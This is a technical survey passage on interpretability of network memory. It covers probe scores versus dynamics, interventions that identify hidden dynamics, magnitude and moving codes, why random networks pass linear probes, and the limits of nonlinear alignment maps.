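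Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, studied this with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how a nerve cell produces electrical impulses. The equations contain three hidden variables, n, m and h, that control the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. Each moves towards a level that depends on the voltage V:

dx/dt = [x∞(V) − x] / τ(V).

Zang and colleagues trained models to predict simulated recordings of current and voltage, without showing them the hidden variables. After training, they fitted a decoder, which could be nonlinear, to predict the hidden variables from a model's internal state and the voltage. They used the chain rule to calculate how fast the decoded value would change under the model's own dynamics, and compared this rate with the one given by the true equation.

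For m, the fastest of the three, they scored the decoded value and its rate of change on the same data, from simulations in which the experimenter sets the voltage:

| Dimensions of the model's state | R² for m from voltage alone | R² for m from state and voltage | R² for the rate of change of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

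A decoder using only the voltage did very well, because m follows the voltage closely. The model's state added information, reducing the remaining squared error by about 67 to 77%. But without the voltage-only column, a score above 0.99 would have greatly overstated what the model had learned.

A decoded value can be accurate even when its rate of change is not. Suppose the true variable is sin t and the decoded value is sin t + 0.1 sin 10t. The error has 1% of the variance of the true variable, so R² is 0.99. The true rate of change is cos t and the decoded one is cos t + cos 10t. The error in the rate has as much variance as the true rate, so R² for the rate is zero.

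The Hodgkin–Huxley equations give an exact version of this. If e is the error in the decoded value x̂, and f(x) is the true rate of change at x, then

dx̂/dt − f(x) = [dx̂/dt − f(x̂)] − e/τ.

A short time constant τ magnifies the last term, so a fast variable such as m is especially vulnerable. The two terms on the right can also cancel or reinforce each other, so decoders with nearly identical R² for the value can differ greatly in their dynamics.

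The comparison gives high scores when the dynamics are right. Zang and colleagues applied it to known transformations of the true variables and got R² values of 0.995 and 0.970 for the rate of change. Other kinds of model had the same gap, including the S4D state-space model, which scored 0.993 for m and 0.406 for its rate of change. Since m is a fast variable in a simulated cell, the experiment doesn't measure how well networks store information. But it does show that a good probe score doesn't establish that the decoded quantity follows the right update rule, or, if that quantity is a memory, that it lasts the right length of time.

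### Can interventions recover the true dynamics?

Several mechanisms may fit the same recordings equally well, but they usually respond differently to perturbation. Qian and colleagues call direct perturbation the obvious way to confirm an attractor. Two papers from 2026 prove that interventions can identify the hidden dynamics under certain conditions.

In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) consider a hidden state x that follows nonlinear dynamics with Gaussian noise, and recordings that depend on x. They prove that, without interventions, the recordings determine x only up to an invertible linear map and a shift. A coordinate of the fitted state could therefore be any mixture of the true coordinates. A hard intervention sets one or more true coordinates and cuts their dependence on the past, which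 rules out most mixtures. If for every pair of coordinates some intervention affects exactly one of them, only the order of the coordinates and the scale and zero point of each remain unknown.

Simulations tested whether fitted models could distinguish three explanations of how a brain might accumulate evidence for a decision: a point attractor driven by input, a line attractor, and two separate stable states. A nonlinear model fitted to data that included interventions recovered all three. A linear model merged the two stable states into one, because interventions can't make up for a model too simple to represent the true dynamics.

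Recovery of the hidden states also depended on the number of interventions. For the system with two stable states, the correlation between the fitted and true hidden states rose from near chance with no interventions to near its maximum with about 600. The models reconstructed the recordings almost perfectly throughout, so reconstruction accuracy could not be used to detect a wrong hidden state. Accuracy in predicting a whole run from its starting state was a much better indicator of whether the hidden state was right.

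The theorem requires that the recordings would determine the complete hidden state if there were no noise. The chain does not meet this condition when the researcher records 5% of its units, so the theorem does not solve the problem Qian and colleagues described. The theorem also requires interventions that fully override the past, and Tolle and colleagues acknowledge that electrical stimulation of a brain may not do so.

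Mussabayeva, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Source Dynamics from Unknown Local Interventions*, allow fewer sensors than sources of activity, but assume linear dynamics. Their method rests on a simple observation. Take the update

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + c x₂(t) and x₂(t+1) = b x₂(t).

If every experiment starts with activity only in x₁, then x₂ stays at zero and b and c can't be determined from any amount of data. A researcher can find both by changing the rule for x₂ at one step so that it also receives v times x₁. Starting from (1, 0), the state then moves to (0.5, v) instead of (0.5, 0), so it differs from the unchanged run by (0, v). One step later the difference is (cv, bv), and dividing by v gives c and b. The researcher doesn't need to know v in advance if they know how the sensors respond to each source, because they can then work out from the immediate response which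 source changed and by how much.

Mussabayeva and colleagues simulated brain recordings from 12 sources, only four of which ordinary experiments could activate. With eight unknown local changes and enough repetitions, they recovered the dynamics in all 32 simulated systems. Methods that used only the unchanged runs failed in all 32, even when the sensors revealed the state of every source.

These results depend on knowing how the sensors respond to each source and what state each experiment starts in. When the assumed conductivity of the skull was wrong, the method still identified the right sources, but the median error in the dynamics was 11 to 28%, even without noise. Changes that also affected a neighbouring source caused failures that more data did not remove.

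Both sets of assumptions are easier to meet in an artificial network, where a researcher can set any unit exactly and rerun the same input. The researcher also has the whole update rule, and so can calculate the Jacobian instead of inferring it from recordings. The theorems matter more when a small model is fitted to a large network's activations, because the small model can have false attractors for the same reasons as models of the brain.

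### Tests for storage, background and lookup

For a direction or block of the state that looks slow, four tests make different predictions, provided that the later inputs stay the same.

| Test | The value is stored here | Constant background | Copy of a value stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare runs that differ only in the value | Activity differs | Activity is the same | Activity differs |
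| Replace the activity once with its average over other runs | Later behaviour loses the value | Little effect | The value returns at the next step |
| Copy in the activity from a run with another value, once | The new value lasts | No change | The old value returns at the next step |
| Change the suspected source after the activity has appeared | No effect | No effect | The activity changes |

In a real network, a point attractor may also undo a partial transplant, so the return of the old value does not prove that the network looked it up. The researcher should also find the source of the value and show that changing it changes the activity. Rubin and colleagues did something close to this. They blocked attention to the altered sentence, and later tokens lost the information about it.

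In a transformer, the source may be the original text or a value that the model computed partway through. Suppose a character in a story adds apples to a basket and removes some, and a probe can read the current number at every later token. The model could have computed the number once, at the end of the last relevant sentence, or it could recompute it from the story at each token. To distinguish these, the researcher can replace the cache entries for the end of that sentence with entries from a story that has a different total. If the probe then reads the new number at later tokens, the model was using a stored result. If it still reads the old number, the researcher should replace the entries for the individual additions and removals. In a hybrid model, the researcher also needs to replace the matrices separately, because either kind of layer could hold the number.

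A proposed follow-up to the Gemma study would use text with a labelled running quantity, such as a count or the state of a proof. Regressing the slow directions on that quantity would show whether any of them tracks the value as it changes, or only the style of the passage. The regression would not show where the model stores the value, because a copy the model looks up would track it as closely as a stored one. Finding that out would require changing the activity along a slow direction at one token and measuring whether the change persists many tokens later.

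## Whether a stored variable has a fixed linear location

A linear probe has one set of weights, a slow mode has one eigenvector, and a subspace transplant uses one projection. Researchers who use these methods therefore assume that a variable lies along the same directions whatever else the network is storing, and often that it stays there from one step to the next. These assumptions fail in some networks, where a linear method can miss a variable that the network stores. However, a more flexible method may find the variable even in an untrained network.

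### Items stored at different scales

Suppose a network has to remember three symbols, each of them A or B. It has one unit for A and one for B. It adds 1 to the matching unit for the first symbol, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third. The sequence B, A, B gives

h = 1 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (0.1, 1.01).

The second unit is larger, so the first symbol is B. Subtracting (0, 1) leaves (0.1, 0.01), so the second symbol is A. Subtracting (0.1, 0) leaves (0, 0.01), so the third is B. The state holds the sequence the way a decimal number holds its digits.

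Linear regression can't separate the three symbols. If all eight sequences are equally likely, a linear probe has an R² of 0.99 for the first symbol, 0.01 for the second and 0.0001 for the third. Transplants can't separate them either, because the two units always sum to 1.11 and all eight states therefore lie on one line. Copying the component along this line replaces the whole sequence, and copying the perpendicular component changes nothing.

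A researcher who knows the scales can still easily edit one symbol. Adding 0.1 × [(0, 1) − (1, 0)] changes the second symbol from A to B and gives (0, 1.11), the state for B, B, B. All three symbols therefore share one write direction and differ only in how far they move the state along it. None of them has an exact read direction. If the network simply holds this state through a delay, the dynamics don't help separate the symbols either, because every direction has an eigenvalue of 1.

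In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code like this in small GRUs. The networks read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order, receiving each output as the next input. The researchers first used distributed alignment search to look for a separate subspace for each position. They then looked for subspaces that held pairs of neighbouring symbols.

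When both searches failed on the smallest networks, they examined the gates that control how strongly a GRU writes each input. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol would enter the state at a smaller scale than the one before. In a 1,024-unit network, different groups of units closed sharply at different positions, which gave each symbol its own part of the state.

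To test the idea, they learned a vector e for each symbol and a scale for each position j, and replaced one symbol with another by computing

h' = h + s(j) ⊙ (e_new − e_old).

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so each unit can have its own scale. The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced the intended sequence.

| Units in network | Sequences repeated correctly | One subspace per symbol | One subspace per pair | Edit by scale |
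|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The edit by scale worked about 90% of the time on average. Accuracy fell to 21% when the way the scale changed with position was fixed instead of learned.

The edit also worked on the largest networks, which had a separate subspace for every symbol. Because each unit has its own scale, the formula can roughly imitate groups of units that close at different times, so its success doesn't prove that a network uses a magnitude code. The argument that the small networks use one also depends on the pattern of their gates and on the failure of the linear alternatives.

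Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use magnitudes because they lack room for a separate direction for each symbol at each position. With 30 symbols and nine positions, that would take 270 directions, but the state has only 64 dimensions. Magnitudes suit this task because the network outputs the symbols in order. After it outputs the first symbol, it receives that symbol back as an input and can subtract it, which leaves the next one largest. A network that had to recall the fifth symbol on demand could not easily use the same method.

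A linear probe and a small nonlinear one failed to recover the sequence from the 64-unit networks when they had to predict every symbol at once. A probe that removed the symbols one by one recovered it with 98% accuracy. The paper's claim that the sequence is impossible to decode without feeding the symbols back is probably too strong, because a deep enough probe could do the same subtractions internally.

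These are small networks with a simple task, and an agent that stores a single left-or-right cue has no need to stack values like this. The researchers point out that language models represent many features in a fairly small residual stream, so they may be under similar pressure, but the researchers did not test this.

### Codes that move

A variable can also have a good read direction at every step without having the same one throughout. Write the state as

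h(t) = m(t) + s u(t),

where s is the stored value, m(t) is activity that is the same in every run, and u(t) is the direction in which the value shows. If only m(t) changes, a probe fitted at one step needs only a new intercept to work at another. If u(t) turns, its weights become wrong too.

The rotating network from the section on dynamics is an extreme case. Its two units go from (a, b) to (−b, a) at each step. A linear probe fitted at any one step perfectly recovers a. But if a and b are independent with a mean of zero, a linear probe for a fitted to states pooled from all four phases of the cycle has an R² of zero, even though the network never loses the value.

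Someone who knows the update can carry the probe forward instead of refitting it. If h(t+1) = J h(t), the new weights w' have to satisfy

Jᵀ w' = w,

because then w'·h(t+1) = w·h(t). In the rotating network, the weights for a go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), then (−1, 0), then (0, −1), and back to the start. If a step erases the value, the equation has no solution. This is a good reason to use probes and dynamics together, since the probe gives the variable a name and the update predicts where to look for it next.

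*Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* (Kim, Chow and Averbeck, 2025) studied a memory whose neural representation moves while an animal does other things. Monkeys chose repeatedly between two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%. The probabilities swapped once in each block of 80 trials, at an unpredictable trial near the middle. To detect the swap, a monkey had to carry its evidence from one trial to the next while looking at cues, making choices and receiving rewards.

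The researchers recorded between 573 and 1,023 neurons at a time in the prefrontal cortex and used regression to find an axis for the probability that a swap had happened. Before the cue, activity along this axis was steady, as it would be on a line attractor. When the cue appeared, it rose quickly, then fluctuated and decayed until the reward. Small differences between trials shrank before the monkey fixated on the screen but grew at the cue.

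The activity still carried the evidence despite this movement. The whole path was usually higher on trials after an unrewarded choice and lower on trials after a rewarded one. A model that received the activity from half a second before the cue predicted the rest of the path with an error of 13% of its amplitude, and it did better than a model trained on shuffled starting points in 86% of trials. The value could therefore still be read by comparing each trial with the average path, but treating a fixed level of activity as "a swap is likely" would lead to errors in the middle of every trial.

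Kim and colleagues' regression gave one fixed axis, so it shows activity moving along that axis but leaves open whether the best axis itself turns during a trial. One reviewer objected that regression may not isolate the dimension along which a network computes this probability, and wanted the researchers to derive the axis from the updates of the 40 recurrent networks they had also trained on the task. Another reviewer added that activity along the axis depends on activity elsewhere, so the researchers should have analysed the full state before projecting it. Both methodological objections seem right to me, and Kim and colleagues left other ways of finding the axis to future work. Their networks do provide some causal evidence, since perturbing activity along the regression axis biased the networks' choices.

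### Reading a memory whose contents change place

In some architectures, the stored value moves from one group of units to another by design. The video model in *Grid or Nodes?* has a 33-by-33 map of the floor centred on the agent, with 256 features in each cell. As a block slides or the agent turns, the model shifts the block's features to a different cell. A probe on one fixed cell would nearly always miss the block, so the researchers applied the same linear probe to every cell and took the cell that matched best.

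The first section compared this probe with a much larger convolutional one on hidden blocks, and the table adds results for visible blocks. The model received 70 frames and then had to predict 70 more without receiving any of them.

| Blocks | Linear probe, one cell at a time | Convolutional probe, whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| Within the camera's field of view | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| Outside it | 66.1% | 88.6% |

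Only the exact cell counted as correct, so chance was below 0.1%. The 66.1% is the share of unseen blocks whose position the model stores in the block's own cell in a form that a linear probe can read. This is a lower bound on what the memory contains, because the probe would miss any block that the model stored one cell to the left of its true position, even though that error would be easy to correct.

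The 88.6% shows that the whole grid contains enough information to locate many more blocks, although the convolutional probe may compute some of those positions itself. As the researchers acknowledge, the probes differ in both how much of the grid they cover and how complicated a function they can compute, so the gap has at least two possible causes. Testing a nonlinear probe on single cells and a linear probe on small neighbourhoods would help separate these causes. The neighbourhood probe would be especially useful because the model's own update mixes information from neighbouring cells.

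The close agreement for blocks in view is also weaker evidence than it seems. During prediction, the model draws each frame from its memory and then writes that frame back into the cells in view. The researchers think this makes those blocks easier to read, even though the model receives no new information about them.

### Lost information or a shifted code

A probe trained under ordinary conditions may fail after a disturbance, either because the network has lost the variable or because the network now encodes it differently. Suppose a probe's R² is 0.80 on ordinary runs and 0.50 on disturbed ones. If a new probe trained on disturbed runs reaches 0.75 on them, most of the drop came from a change in how the network encodes the variable.

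*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* uses this distinction to study a drone controller whose commands a supervisor sometimes overrides. The researchers ran each simulated flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an interruption and once without. They compared the flights in two ways that allow for a shifted code. One subtracts an estimate of the extra error from using the ordinary probe on interrupted flights. The other fits a separate probe to each kind of flight.

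After an interruption, linear probes generally recovered less information about the flight. The losses were largest for past conditions and for variables tied to the controller's next command, and smaller for current conditions, which the controller can partly infer from new observations.

The researchers also copied the LSTM's state from the interrupted flight into the uninterrupted one, without changing the drone's position or current observation. This raised the later collision rate by 4.6%, so the changed state did some harm by itself. The result doesn't show whether the variable was lost or its encoding shifted, but this difference may matter less for controlling the drone than for probing the state. A researcher can fit a new probe after the interruption, but the controller's output layer keeps its old weights. If the encoding shifts and those weights can't decode it, the controller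 may behave as if the variable were lost.

The researchers note that a lower probe score does not necessarily mean the information is permanently lost, and they recommend trying nonlinear probes. A simpler possibility is that some of the missing information was in the LSTM's cell vector. They fitted their probes to the output vector, while the transplant copied both vectors. The cell vector also made the largest contribution to the difference in commands after an interruption.

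### A count that a linear probe could not find

An exploratory study posted on a web forum in August 2026 used probes to look for a hidden login state in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model read records of simulated sessions in which three failed logins locked the account, but the records did not include the lock itself. A linear probe identified the session's state, out of six, with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for a guess based only on the words in the record. Where the order of events mattered, the probe's accuracy was 80.8%, and no method that ignored order could exceed 60.4%, so the activations reflected the order of events and not just their counts.

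The probe could not distinguish two failures from three, and it scored at chance (50.8%) on the cases where order mattered. To check whether the model had stored a wrong count, the researcher trained two more probes on separate halves of the data and compared their answers wherever the original probe had made a mistake. The two probes agreed only 34% of the time, so the mistakes probably didn't come from a consistent wrong count that a linear probe could read, and the researcher concluded that the model keeps no count.

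The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. A count stored nonlinearly could produce the same disagreement, because each probe would be fitting noise. The failed attempts also remain in the transformer's cache, so the model could compute the count when a later output depends on it. The probe's accuracy on "two failures" fell from 82% right after a failed attempt to 10% after five to eight irrelevant turns. This could mean that the information fades, or that its direction changes and a single probe for all delays no longer matches it. Fitting a separate probe at each delay would help distinguish these two explanations.

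Testing how the model handles later events would be more informative than taking another snapshot. Another login attempt is allowed after two failures but not once the account is locked. A researcher could add that attempt to both kinds of record and check whether the model predicts different responses. The study did not test the model's behavior, so it lacks this comparison.

### Why a random network can pass a linear probe

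The opposite mistake is to treat a successful linear probe as evidence that the network organises its activity around the variable. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why a linear probe can succeed on a wide, untrained network. Each random unit computes some nonlinear function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough different functions can approximate almost any smooth quantity, much as a sum of sine waves can approximate almost any curve.

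In one simulation, a random network received a scrambled version of two numbers. A linear probe recovered both almost perfectly once the network had about 100 hidden units. Training could not improve the probe's score much, so the score could not distinguish a trained network from a random one.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests.

**Reverse predictivity** measures how much of the activity the variables explain. If z contains the variables and W and μ give the best linear prediction of the activations h, then

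R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − Wz − μ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖².

Suppose a state has ten units of equal variance, one of which equals the variable while the other nine are uncorrelated with it. An ordinary probe has an R² of 1, but R²_rev is 0.1. With r variables, R²_rev cannot exceed the share of the state's variance contained in its top r principal components. The measure is close to the encoding probe that Shen and colleagues used.

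**Spectral concentration** measures whether the variables explain the leading principal components, after rescaling those components to equal variance.

**Transfer** measures whether a probe trained under one set of conditions works under another.

With 1,024 hidden units, the random network's R²_rev was about 0.2. A network trained to output the two numbers had an R²_rev of 0.78, or 0.99 when the training also penalised large weights. The ordinary probe's R² was 1.000 for both trained networks.

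The researchers then applied the tests to DINOv3, a pretrained image model, using drawings of four people and two animals in two visual styles. The variables were the figures' positions.

| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Average share explained of the top 32 components | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Correlation when the probe moves to the other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

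A better choice of ridge penalty raised the random network's ordinary R² to 0.66, which makes the first row much less impressive. The other rows still favour the pretrained model, although the positions explain a fairly small part of the activity even in those rows. The transfer result is a correlation, which ignores errors of scale. After the researchers corrected the scale, the pretrained model's R² in the new style was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

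Low scores on these tests rule out what Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, in which the chosen variables account for most of the activity, but high scores don't prove that the network has one. Requiring variables to account for most of the activity is a demanding standard for stored information, and not always relevant. A single left-or-right cue might occupy a tiny share of a 256-unit state and still determine every turn, while the state sink described earlier takes up most of a memory matrix and contains little information about the prompt. Transfer is the most useful of the three tests for memory, because a read direction that works only with familiar distractors and delays is probably picking up something besides the stored value.

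### Aligning any network with any algorithm

Transplants test what the network does with the value, but they avoid the problem only if the researcher restricts how to choose what to copy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider transplants that first pass the hidden states through a one-to-one function φ. The researcher copies some coordinates of φ(h_donor) into φ(h), then applies the inverse of φ to get a new hidden state. If φ is a rotation, this is an ordinary subspace transplant. The paper examines what happens when φ can be any one-to-one function.

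The answer is that the test becomes empty. Sutter and colleagues prove that some φ will align a network perfectly with any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
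- The network solves the task.

In a lookup table, for example, each input has its own state, so φ can assign that state a pair of codes, one for the value the algorithm would compute and one for the input's identity. Copying the first code from a donor with a different value produces a pair that no ordinary input has. The inverse of φ can therefore map this pair to any unused state that gives the output the algorithm requires. Every transplant then succeeds, but φ performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

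The theorem shows only that such a function exists, and a researcher might never find it from limited data. So Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks to serve as φ and scored them on held-out examples. In one task, Pythia language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm determines the order of the two names, then uses it to choose the answer.

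With the nonlinear φ, transplants matched this algorithm 100% of the time in models with random weights. They also matched it, though less accurately, in trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that could not do the task. A random transformer still preserves a great deal of information about its input. The learned φ can compute the order of the names from that information, then find a state that makes the model output the required name.

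Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect alignment in the 410-million-parameter model only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. Nonlinear maps with one or two layers succeeded earlier in training, and one with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout. The simplest map that works is therefore some evidence of what training has done, even though the success of the most powerful map is almost none.

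The powerful maps had limits in practice. In a smaller network that compared pairs of vectors, one proposed algorithm began by copying the first vector. No map did much better than 50% on this algorithm, even though the hidden state seemed to contain the vector. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity.

### Between too weak and too strong

A probe or map can be too weak to find a variable, or strong enough to compute the variable rather than find it, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a strength between these extremes. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise, and Voita and Titov's description lengths measure how much effort it needs, but neither determines how complicated the network's own encoding may be.

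A researcher can fit a series of increasingly flexible probes, rather than just one, to both the trained network and an untrained one. Comparing the results shows whether training made the variable easier to find. If only the most flexible probe works, and it works just as well on random weights, the result is no evidence of learned storage. Failure of a flexible probe is more informative than failure of a simple one. *Grid or Nodes?* fine-tuned its video model on blocks that moved diagonally or faster than before, and new probes trained on those videos still located no more than 13% of the blocks that were out of view. This makes it unlikely that a flexible probe can produce positions that the network doesn't store.

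The number of parameters is also a poor guide to choosing a probe. On the 64-unit GRUs, a general nonlinear probe failed, but one that subtracted the symbols in order succeeded because its design was based on how the gates closed. Csordás and colleagues also tried their scale-based edit on small networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs during training, and which store symbols in separate subspaces. The edit worked much less well on these networks, so it was flexible enough to find a magnitude code but could not create one in every network.
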